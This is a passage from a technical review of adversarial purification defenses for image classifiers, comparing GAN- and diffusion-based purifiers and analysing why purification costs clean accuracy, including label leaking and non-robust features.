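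Clean accuracy fell by about a point or less, even though the generator had never received a clean image as input during training. But it worked mainly on perturbations like those it was trained on. The training attack, FGSM, changes nearly every pixel a little, and on MNIST the attacks that concentrate their changes in a few pixels reduced accuracy far more. Raising the FGSM perturbation on MNIST from 0.3, the size used in training, to 0.4 also cut accuracy from 97.2% to 79.0%.

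A single forward pass also gives an attacker easy gradients, and attackers who used them later defeated APE-GAN.

### Training on several attacks

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, tried to reduce the dependence on one attack by training on a mixture of attacks. Their generator follows pix2pix, a GAN for tasks such as turning satellite photographs into maps. Their discriminator scores patches of the image separately, which gives the generator feedback on where its output looks wrong. The loss gives the pixel term (here the sum of absolute differences) a weight of 100 and adds a feature term with a weight of 1. The features come from VGG19, a standard pretrained network, rather than from the classifier under attack.

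They also added residual blocks, which compute $F(x)+x$ instead of $F(x)$. When part of an image needs no repair, a block only has to learn $F(x)=0$ there to leave it unchanged. On ImageNet, these blocks raised accuracy under PGD from 58.9% to 69.8%.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained on 18,000 images attacked by six methods and tested on 5,000. Their headline result is that accuracy on attacked images recovered from near zero to an average of 72%. That figure matches the best of their three classifiers, InceptionResNetV2, which averaged 72.4% over seven attacks. InceptionV3 averaged 69.3% and ResNet50V2 averaged 57.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 79.3% to 76.5% for InceptionResNetV2, from 76.8% to 76.1% for InceptionV3 and from 67.0% to 62.4% for ResNet50V2.

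The attacks in this test were probably mild. A related experiment with the same undefended accuracies lists a perturbation size of 0.01, a third of the usual 8/255. Zhang and colleagues also found that saving attacked images to a file and reloading them made classifiers noticeably more accurate, so they skipped that step in testing. Combining two general image-enhancement methods, wavelet denoising and super-resolution, gave an average accuracy of 71.4% with InceptionResNetV2, only a point less than the trained GAN.

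When Zhang and colleagues trained separate purifiers on one attack each, most of them also worked well against most other attacks. The exception was AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. With InceptionV3, a purifier trained on PGD scored 71.1% under PGD but 27.8% under AutoAttack. One trained on AutoAttack scored 70.8% under AutoAttack and at least 64% under every other attack tested. Testing the PGD-trained purifier only on the older attacks would not have revealed its weakness to AutoAttack.

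### Why attacked images can score higher than clean ones

On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier that Zhang and colleagues used scored 89.6% on clean images. With the purifier in front, it scored 94.6% on images attacked with FGSM, 92.9% under PGD and 91.6% under Carlini-Wagner. A purifier that recovered the clean images exactly would have returned accuracy only to 89.6%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) documents a likely cause, called label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation contains information about that label, which a network trained on such images can learn to use. In one ImageNet experiment, a network trained on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on clean images and 86% to 89% on attacked ones.

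A purifier can exploit the leak without seeing a label, because the perturbation points away from the true class. If the purifier subtracts slightly too much of the perturbation, it pushes the image toward the true class. This can even correct images that the classifier originally got wrong. A real attacker need not use perturbations that reveal the true class, so the extra accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

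The usual remedy for label leaking is to compute the attack from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. This may not be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even with attacks that did not use the true label, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks.

### What the design gives up compared with projection

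The clearest advantage of these networks over Defense-GAN is speed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, their generator purified a CIFAR-10 image in 3.5 milliseconds, while Defense-GAN took 3,750 milliseconds. Accuracy on clean images is usually higher too, because the networks can output any image. Defense-GAN can output only images its generator can produce, and in the same tests it scored under 10% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing.

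This freedom is also a weakness, because a trained generator can learn to copy its input, whereas projection moves every image to the range, whatever the attack. If the defender includes pairs of identical clean images in training to protect clean accuracy, copying the input matches the target exactly for those pairs. Copying also produces little error on the attacked pairs, as the pixel error of 0.001 shows.

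In *LightPure*, Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) built a one-pass purifier for mobile devices. Their initial version learned mostly to copy its input, which preserved clean accuracy but gave little robustness. They fixed this by adding random noise to each training image twice and training the generator to recover a clean image from the noisier copy, so that copying the input no longer worked. The change lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 but hardly affected it on a dataset of traffic signs.

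High clean accuracy after purification can mean that the purifier restores images well or that it barely changes them. Distinguishing between the two requires testing the purifier against an attack it was not trained on.

### EITGAN: adding a helpful perturbation

*EITGAN* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) aims to raise clean accuracy, not just preserve it. In its generator, a super-resolution network produces a restored image $x_{sr}$, and a second network produces a "positive perturbation" $x_{pert}$ meant to push the classifier toward the right answer. A final layer mixes the color channels of $0.6\,x_{sr}+0.4\,x_{pert}$. The training loss weights the label term at 100 and the pixel term at 0.01.

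The published algorithm compares the output with the attacked image, not the clean one, in both the pixel and the discriminator terms. If the code does the same, only the label term trains the generator to alter the attacked image.

Zhao and colleagues tested EITGAN on five ImageNet classes with three classifiers, each 80.0% accurate on clean images. They report that accuracy after purification was 82.9%, 85.0% and 83.5% on clean images, 90% to 93% under PGD and up to 97.5% under FGSM. But these figures come from separate purifiers, each trained on the kind of input it was tested on, and a defender does not know in advance which kind will arrive. Under PGD, accuracy with the purifiers trained only on clean images was 68.9%, 25.4% and 23.7%.

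A fairer test uses one purifier for all inputs. Trained on FGSM images, EITGAN scored 80.2%, 81.4% and 80.1% on clean images and 87% to 91% under PGD. It still did not reduce clean accuracy, but most of the improvement disappeared. Label leaking probably also inflates the attacked figures, since they are again well above the clean ones.

Purification can also move an attacked image further from the original. Zhao and colleagues measured how close each image was to its original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means a closer match. With Inception-V3, images attacked by PGD had a PSNR of 34.2 before purification and 27.0 after it, so EITGAN increased the squared error about fivefold. Purified clean images had a PSNR of 23.2, equivalent to a typical change of about 18/255 per value,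 which is more than twice the usual limit for an attack.

A test with only five classes is also easy. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, EITGAN raised one classifier's accuracy from 0.3% to 2.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less effective as the number of classes grows.

### AToP: hide, repaint and tune

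Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start by destroying part of the image. They compared three ways of doing so:

- hide a random quarter of the image in small square patches, and let a GAN trained to fill gaps repaint them;
- add strong random noise to the whole image before hiding the patches;
- add the noise, repeat the hiding with four masks that together cover the image, and keep only the repainted pixels.

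In the last version, if the mask $m_i$ is 0 on hidden pixels and 1 elsewhere, and $\eta$ is the noise, the output is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}(1-m_i)\odot G\big(m_i\odot(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. No pixel of the input reaches the classifier directly.

They then tune the GAN on images attacked with FGSM, keeping the classifier frozen and adding a label term with a weight of 0.1 to the GAN's original pixel and discriminator loss terms. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent before and after this tuning, with perturbations of 8/255. The attacker computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

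| Transformation | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide patches | 93.4 → 93.4 | 16.6 → 92.0 | 0 → 39.5 |
| Add noise, hide patches | 84.2 → 90.0 | 55.1 → 89.8 | 68.0 → 84.4 |
| Add noise, repaint everything | 76.0 → 80.0 | 68.0 → 70.9 | 70.3 → 73.4 |

Without tuning, destroying more of the image increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Hiding patches alone failed completely under PGD, because the perturbation remained in the visible three-quarters of the image. Tuning improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for the noisier versions, and adding noise before hiding patches worked best. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, tuning this version raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.2% and accuracy under PGD from 77.3% to 82.0%.

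Repainting the whole image was less safe than it appears in the table. When Lin and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over many random draws and limited the perturbation's $L_2$ norm to 1, the tuned version of repainting scored 41.6%, compared with 68.8% for noise and patches. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of 1.74, so these perturbations were smaller by that measure.

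In the broadest comparison of AToP, again on CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier scored 94.8% on clean images and 0% under every attack. With the noise-and-patches version of AToP, it scored 89.1% on clean images, 71.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 56.4% under an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. An adversarially trained classifier scored 86.8%, 49.0% and 4.8% on the same three tests. AToP is evidently more robust to a new kind of attack, though each accuracy under attack was measured on only 512 test images.

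### Purifier or part of the classifier?

When the loss includes a label term, the generator and the frozen classifier act as a single deeper network $f(G(x))$, and tuning trains its first layers. AToP's tuning is therefore adversarial training with most of the network fixed. It should share the weaknesses of adversarial training, and the hide-patches version does. After tuning on FGSM, it scored 92.0% under FGSM but only 39.5% under PGD, much like the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM.

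Lin and colleagues observe that tuning "introduces some additional information to improve classification accuracy". This information comes from the labeled data used to train the generator, since processing an image alone adds no evidence about its label. In effect, the generator predicts the label and encodes that prediction in the image in a form the classifier can use.

When Zhao and colleagues paired EITGAN purifiers with classifiers they had not been tuned for, accuracy on clean images fell in all six combinations, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. With the right classifier, the same kind of purifier had raised it by 3 to 5 points. A clean image should work with any competent classifier, but signals tailored to one network may confuse another. EITGAN therefore at least partly tailors images to its own classifier.

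*Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) describes a purifier that was tuned against attacks on one classifier but also protected others with high accuracy. Tuning it with several classifiers at once improved that protection. Classifiers trained on the same task probably share enough weaknesses for part of the correction to transfer.

Training a purifier with labels is reasonable and clearly helps AToP, but it removes one of purification's main attractions, that an engineer can put the same purifier in front of any classifier. A label-tuned purifier needs testing with each new classifier and may need retuning. The fair comparison for its accuracy is an adversarially trained network, not an untuned purifier.

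### PureVQ-GAN: cleaning the training data

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses neither labels nor pairs of attacked and clean images. It addresses a different threat, data poisoning, in which the attacker perturbs a small part of the training set so that the trained classifier makes a mistake the attacker chose. The defender purifies every training image before the classifier learns from it, and purifies test images too.

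The purifier's encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8×8 grid of vectors. The purifier then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors, and its decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the grid holds $64\times 9=576$ bits, compared with 24,576 in the original image. The idea is that a faint perturbation usually won't change which entry is nearest, so it disappears.

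Training uses a pixel loss, a discriminator term with a weight of 0.1, and a term that keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook. The training set can be the poisoned one because most of its images are clean. In the tests, attackers poisoned 1% of the images. The table gives the attack's success rate and then clean accuracy, both in percent.

| Poisoning attack | No defense | JPEG compression | PureVQ-GAN |
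|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | 44.0 / 94.8 | 0 / 90.0 | 0 / 92.8 |
| Narcissus | 44.0 / 94.9 | 1.8 / 92.9 | 1.6 / 94.6 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 46.0 / 89.8 | 0 / 90.4 | 0 / 91.4 |

Ordinary JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well as PureVQ-GAN, whose main advantage is one to three points of clean accuracy. When Branch and colleagues removed the discriminator, the defense remained strong, but the images became blurry and clean accuracy fell. The codebook is mainly responsible for stopping the poison, and even 64 entries were enough to bring the attack success rate close to zero. A larger codebook mainly preserved more detail, up to about 500 or 600 entries. The purifier hardly used any entries beyond that.

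## Why the transformation removes real information

In theory, purification should leave clean images alone. Samangouei and colleagues justify Defense-GAN with a limit on the reconstruction error. If $G_t$ is the generator after $t$ steps of training, then under ideal conditions

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\min_z\|G_t(z)-x\|_2\right]\longrightarrow 0.$$

The average distance between a clean image and the closest image the generator can produce shrinks to zero.

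The generator needs enough capacity to represent the data, or it will be unable to produce some clean images however long it trains. Training has to converge until generated images have the same distribution as real ones, or the generator will miss images it could have learned to produce. The search also has to find the best latent code, or Defense-GAN will return a wrong image even when the generator can produce the right one. The convergence condition assumes most of the conclusion, since a generator whose images have exactly the real distribution can produce real images.

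The limit also describes only the average over images like the training data. If one image in a hundred lies at a distance of 1 from the range and the rest at 0.01, the average is about 0.02. An image from another source, such as a photograph with unusual colors, isn't included in the average.

A search that reproduces clean images more faithfully also reproduces more of the perturbation. In one MNIST test, raising the number of gradient descent steps from 400 to 1,600 increased clean accuracy from 98.7% to 99.6% but reduced accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks from 93.3% to 90.8%.

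### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, whose values can be negative, and the generator can produce only images with equal pixels, $(t,t)$. The closest such image to $(a,b)$ has $t=(a+b)/2$, so projection replaces both pixels with their average.

If an attacker changes the image $(1,1)$ to $(1.2,0.8)$, projection restores $(1,1)$, as the defender wanted. But projection also turns the legitimate image $(1,-1)$ into $(0,0)$. After projection, a classifier that labels images by whether their two pixels agree will label every image "agree".

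The perturbation, $(0.2,-0.2)$, points in the same direction as $(1,-1)$, the content that projection removed from the legitimate image. Projection removes everything along that direction, whether or not an attacker added it.

A new classifier trained on projected images might still recover the label. If the only images with equal pixels are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, then $(0,0)$ can only have come from an image with unequal pixels, and the new classifier can learn that. If $(0,0)$ is also a legitimate image, the classifier can't reliably recover the label from it. No classifier can recover a label that depends on which pixel is brighter, because $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both become $(0,0)$.

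A purifier deletes label information when it gives the same output for images that need different labels, and retraining the classifier can't recover that information. If the outputs differ from the classifier's training images but keep the labels distinguishable, the purifier has only shifted the input, and retraining can recover the lost accuracy.

### Four causes of loss

Four different faults can make a classifier fail on a purified clean image.

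| Cause | What happens to a clean image | Does retraining the classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| The GAN never learned this kind of image | Objects vanish or become more common ones | No, if the label depended on them |
| The generator smooths away fine detail or links between distant parts | Texture or alignment changes | Only by teaching the classifier to use other evidence |
| The search stops at a wrong image | Another object appears, sometimes of another class | Partly, but a better search helps more |
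| The classifier has never seen purified images | The evidence survives in an unfamiliar form | Yes |

The first two delete information that the generator cannot supply. A bad search also deletes information from the output, but the defender can avoid that without changing the generator.

### Images the GAN never learned

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for objects that GANs leave out of scenes. They compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. When they used the GAN to reconstruct individual photographs, it omitted large human figures and fences entirely rather than blurring or distorting them.

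A poor search could also have caused these omissions, so Bau and colleagues searched for the best input to the generator's later layers instead of the best latent code. Those layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so this test is easier to pass. Their method also reproduced the GAN's own images almost perfectly. The generator is therefore the most likely cause of the omissions in reconstructions of real photographs.

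Some GANs omit much more than others. On bedroom photographs, the mismatch in object statistics was 428 for WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN, compared with 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. Samangouei and colleagues trained Defense-GAN's generator with the WGAN-GP procedure, although digits and clothes are much easier for a GAN to cover than bedrooms.

Whether an omission matters depends on the task. A church classifier can do without the people in front of the building, but a purifier that removes them would be disastrous for a pedestrian detector.

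Images can also look realistic and still lack much of what a classifier needs to learn. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained one classifier on real ImageNet photographs and another entirely on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time. When tested on real photographs, the first reached 73.1% top-1 accuracy and the second 42.7%. (The abstract gives the relative decreases as 27.9% for top-1 accuracy and 41.6% for top-5, but the detailed results show that these two figures are swapped.) Images from VQ-VAE-2, another generative model, scored worse on the standard measures of image quality but produced a better classifier, which reached 54.8%.

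This experiment probably overstates the loss under projection. It measures what a GAN usually produces, while projection can use any image the GAN can produce, however rarely. The reconstructions by Bau and colleagues are closer to what a purifier does.

### Fine detail

In natural photographs, broad shapes account for most of the variation in brightness, and fine patterns account for very little. A search that minimizes squared pixel error can therefore get the fine patterns wrong with little increase in error. Missing a stripe pattern with a tenth of the amplitude of a shadow adds only a hundredth as much squared error as missing the shadow.

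*Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes this bias in networks trained to reconstruct images. The gradient of the squared error shrinks as the error approaches zero, so training does little to correct weak components, which in natural images are mostly fine detail. Defense-GAN's search minimizes the same error, so it very likely has the same bias.

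The generator also adds a fault of its own. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found that popular GANs fail to reproduce the balance of coarse and fine patterns in real images. The paper fixed this by adding a training penalty for the mismatch and using filters of at least 5×5 pixels in the generator's final layers, which shows that the fault comes from particular designs rather than from GANs in general. Defense-GAN's generator uses 5×5 filters but not the penalty, so it is unclear how much the fault affects it.

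Newer generators can also get fine detail wrong. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which asks why images from modern text-to-image models make poor training data, cites evidence that diffusion models often err in the other direction and produce too much fine-scale content. It also notes that convolutional classifiers rely heavily on this content, so an error that a person would barely notice can still change the classifier's prediction.

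### A search that stops at the wrong image

Defense-GAN's results on clean MNIST images show that an inadequate search can greatly reduce accuracy on its own. With 100 descent steps from a single random start, a classifier trained on reconstructions scored only 70.4%. With twenty starts, it scored 99.7%. The generator was the same, so it could already produce suitable digits, and nearly all of the accuracy lost with a single start was due to the search.

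A better generator may make this problem worse. Bau and colleagues note that earlier researchers had reconstructed images with 5-layer generators, but that good reconstructions were much harder to get with a 15-layer one. If a defender switches to a larger GAN to cover more kinds of image, the search may reconstruct fewer of them well.

### Unfamiliar inputs

If the generator and search were perfect, a classifier trained on ordinary images would do as well on purified images as one trained on reconstructions. Samangouei and colleagues compared the two classifiers. Their comparison gives a rough way to separate information the transformation shifts from information it deletes. The table shows clean accuracy in percent.

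| Dataset and search | Trained on original images | Trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 steps, 1 start | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| MNIST, 100 steps, 20 starts | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 steps, 1 start | 56.0 | 84.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,600 steps, 10 starts | 91.3 | 96.4 |

With a single start, retraining recovered 28 points on Fashion-MNIST but only 6 on MNIST. The poor reconstructions of clothes evidently still contained much of the information about the label, but in a form the ordinary classifier could not use. Most of the poor reconstructions of digits probably showed the wrong digit.

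The exact figures for Fashion-MNIST may be unreliable. The best of the paper's four main classifiers scored 93.5% on that dataset without purification, so 96.4% after purification is surprisingly high. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the number of starts. For the classifier trained on original images, it was 77.9% with two starts, 67.3% with five and 81.9% with ten.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) describes a related mismatch in purifiers based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. Engineers usually train classifiers on recolored, rotated and blended copies of images so that the classifiers can handle such changes. They usually don't train generative models on these copies, because the models would learn to produce unnatural pictures. A purifier may therefore lower accuracy by shifting an oddly colored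 photograph toward more typical colors, even though the classifier would have recognized the original.

Chen and Lu trace this to the same theorem that justifies diffusion purifiers. It shows that adding noise to attacked images brings their distribution closer to that of clean training images. The same effect applies to unattacked images that differ from the training data, so purification removes legitimate variation along with the attack, much as in the two-pixel example.

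Chen and Lu also measured how much purifiers change clean ImageNet photographs. DiffPure, a leading diffusion purifier, had a PSNR of 25.5, which corresponds to a typical change of about 14/255 per value. Their own purifier, trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, had a PSNR of 34.8, or about 5/255. They argue that clean accuracy does not reveal this damage, because the test images resemble the training data and designers tune their purifiers to do well on them. But changing an image less is not necessarily better, as LightPure's early tendency to copy its input showed. Chen and Lu also tested only attackers who ignore the purifier.

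### Non-robust features

The losses described so far come from imperfect generators, searches and classifiers. But if attacks work by reversing non-robust features, even an ideal purifier could not remove the attacks without also losing evidence about the label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this idea in precise terms. For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

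$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robust if some correlation remains after the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second. Suppose that in the two-pixel world every "left" image is $(1.1,0.9)$ and every "right" image is $(0.9,1.1)$. The difference between the pixels predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can reverse it by changing each pixel by 0.2. Projection prevents this by turning both images into $(1,1)$, but then the classifier can't tell "left" from "right".

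To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the new label, then stored the perturbed image with that label. The resulting training set looks mislabeled to a person, since a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" and only the perturbation connects the two. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

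The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict labels in real photographs. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the harder one.

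The experiment didn't involve a purifier, though, and it doesn't establish how much accuracy a classifier would lose without these patterns, since other features of the image may indicate the same label. The clean accuracy lost in adversarial training gives a rough idea, because such training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns. But it also has other effects, which may account for some of the loss.

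### The dispute over these features

One objection was that some recognizable content might have leaked into the perturbations. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the accuracy in the harder version of the experiment, where recognizable content counts against the right answer.

Another objection is that not all attacks work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful about real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but they claim that non-robust features are enough to make ordinary classifiers vulnerable, not that they are the only cause.

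Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are real features. They argued that truly informative patterns should help under any learning method, and built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels on the non-robust set retained 65% of the accuracy it would have had with normal images. When a diffusion model learned from the same set without labels, a simple classifier built on its internal features retained only 14%. For the robust set, the figures were 88% and 86%. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

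This has limited bearing on purification, because the classifier behind a purifier has usually learned from labels and so relies on these shortcuts whether or not they count as real features. If anything, the result makes their loss more likely, since training a generator without labels does little to make it reproduce them. A classifier trained in another way might not depend on them.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that fragile patterns are partly entangled with meaningful ones. They suggest that a fragile feature may respond to a small part of something recognizable, such as a cat's whiskers. They tested this on networks trained with perturbations and fixed wrong labels, as in the harder version of the original experiment, using test images rebuilt so that only robust features were informative. Without entanglement, these networks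 should have done worse than chance. They scored 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. To the extent that this finding holds, a purifier can't remove fragile patterns as if they were noise separate from the rest of the image.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, draw the most useful distinction for purification, between attacks that manipulate predictive patterns and "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the copies' average prediction about as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would, it manipulates patterns that all the networks learned from the data. If the average prediction barely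 changes, the perturbation is a bug.

Crawford and colleagues applied mild random flips, crops, rotations and color changes to attacked CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Bugs, the examples designed not to fool copies of the model, kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% of them went back to the correct label.

Clean images do not depend on the directions that bugs exploit, so a purifier should be able to remove bugs without deleting much evidence. The perpendicular perturbations that Melamed and colleagues studied are an extreme case. The accuracy loss comes from removing attacks on predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks at small perturbation sizes, while larger attacks mostly used predictive patterns. They caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Still, a defense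 against very small perturbations may lose little clean accuracy, while one against large perturbations probably has to lose more.

### Using the classifier to protect the label

If purification can erase evidence about the label, a natural remedy is to ask the classifier what to keep. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, built a diffusion purifier on this principle, called COUP. An ordinary diffusion purifier moves an image toward higher probability, $\log p(x)$. COUP instead follows the gradient of

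$$\log p(x)+\lambda\log\max_y p(y\mid x),$$

where the second term rewards images that the classifier labels with confidence and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The number of purification steps limits how far the image can move.

A one-dimensional example from the paper shows how moving an input toward higher probability alone can push it toward the wrong class. Two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centered at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. They overlap so much that the most probable point is 0, on the class boundary. A point at $x=0.2$ most likely belongs to the right-hand class, but the gradient of $\log p(x)$ there is about $-0.15$, which moves it toward the boundary. Randomness in the purification process can then push it across. The gradient of the classifier's log-confidence at the same point is about $+0.45$. Adding the two gradients with $\lambda=1$ gives about $+0.30$, which moves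 the point toward the center of its own class.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same process in 14 attacked images that an unguided purifier had failed to repair. The classifier's confidence in the true label fell gradually during purification, then dropped sharply after about 90 steps. With guidance, confidence rose quickly at the start, and the final labels were correct.

COUP's effect on clean accuracy, compared with DiffPure's, varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier scored 96.1%, DiffPure 89.0% and COUP 90.0%. COUP's one-point gain over DiffPure amounts to about five of the 512 test images. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later reported 45.2% for DiffPure and 65.7% for COUP on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, COUP scored 92.1%, slightly below DiffPure's 93.9%. A large gain on CIFAR-100 is plausible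 because more classes mean more boundaries for an image to drift across.

Guidance may also reinforce the wrong label when an attack has succeeded, because that label then has the highest confidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable classifier can misdirect the purifier and that $\lambda$ should depend on the classifier's accuracy.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) varies the amount of noise across the image instead of applying one level everywhere. It adds more noise to the regions that most influence the classifier, because an attacker has most reason to change them, and less to the rest. This protects the background, but the regions with the most evidence about the label receive the strongest purification.

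### Relations between parts of an image

Little direct evidence supports the common claim that GAN purification destroys feature correlations, which are the dependencies between parts of an image that help predict its label.

GANs can get the statistics of pixels wrong. *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices* (2019) identifies generated images by counting how often different pixel values occur together, which works because GANs alter these statistics. But in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks to learn canonical medical image statistics* (2022), GANs trained on several kinds of simulated medical image reproduced both the distribution of gray levels and the autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are at a given distance from each other.

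Neither result shows what happens to an individual image during purification. A GAN could reproduce every average correlation and still move the stripes on a particular shirt. It could also fail to reproduce some correlations that are unrelated to the label.

AMRM-Pure, the purifier by Dou and colleagues, deals with relations between parts of a single image. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones. For each hidden patch, numbers called attention weights determine how much each visible patch contributes. In one photograph, the network rebuilt the hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and the area around it. After an attack, it used distant patches with different colors and shapes.

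Dou and colleagues measured this distortion as the difference between the attention matrices for the attacked image, $A_{\text{adv}}$, and the clean one, $A$. They proved a lower bound on the average error in rebuilding attacked images, which in simplified form is

$$L_{\text{adv}}\ge\tfrac12 L_{\text{clean}}+c\,\|A_{\text{adv}}-A\|^2-b,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constants and the squared difference is an average over images and layers. A large distortion therefore forces a large error. The purifier can't compute the distortion directly because it doesn't have the clean image, so it makes small changes to the input that reduce the rebuilding error instead. In tests on 100 attacked images from each of three datasets, the error and the distortion fell together.

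The paper treats minimizing the two quantities as equivalent, but the bound shows only that a low error limits the average distortion. The constants determine whether that limit is low enough to matter.

The accuracy results do not isolate the value of preserving these relations either. With MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also rebuilds hidden patches, AMRM-Pure scored 92.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.6% under a strong PGD attack on the whole system, compared with 90.3% and 41.7% for COUP. With a plain masked autoencoder, AMRM-Pure scored 88.6% and 40.5%, slightly worse than COUP on both, so much of the advantage may come from the better generative model. Tuning the MaskDiT version with a classification loss raised the scores to 93.1% and 62.1%, but this again depends on labels and not just on relations between patches.

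These experiments provide direct evidence that attacks distort relations between patches and that a purifier can partly restore them. They don't test whether projecting a clean image onto a GAN's range destroys such relations. The claim that it does is mostly inferred from lower clean accuracy, which any of the four causes could explain. A direct test would compare patch relations in clean images before and after projection, and check whether a classifier retrained on the projected images still makes errors where those relations changed.

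## How much clean accuracy is lost

Researchers often say that purifying every image lowers clean accuracy, but few measure by how much. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) cites another paper for this loss and uses it to argue for detecting attacks instead. The most detailed measurements for GAN projection still come from the original Defense-GAN experiments, in which Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of descent steps $L$ and the number of random starts $R$.

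### Digits and clothes

The table gives accuracy in percent with ten random starts. The ordinary classifier was trained on original images, and the retrained one on the generator's reconstructions. The attacked columns give the retrained classifier's accuracy under transferred FGSM perturbations of size 0.3.

| Steps $L$ | MNIST clean, ordinary | MNIST clean, retrained | MNIST attacked | Fashion clean, ordinary | Fashion clean, retrained | Fashion attacked |
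|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 80.4 | 40.4 |
| 100 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 89.5 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 48.1 |
| 200 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 83.7 | 91.5 | 51.2 |
| 400 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 51.3 |
| 800 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 88.3 | 95.9 | 55.2 |
| 1,600 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 53.4 |

The paper does not give the same classifier's accuracy without purification, so the losses can't be calculated directly from these figures. Its four main classifiers scored 96.2% to 99.7% on MNIST and 74.7% to 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST. If the ordinary classifier was as accurate as the best of these, the usual setting of 200 steps and ten starts lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST. The tested classifier was a variant of the weakest of the four, so the true losses may be smaller.

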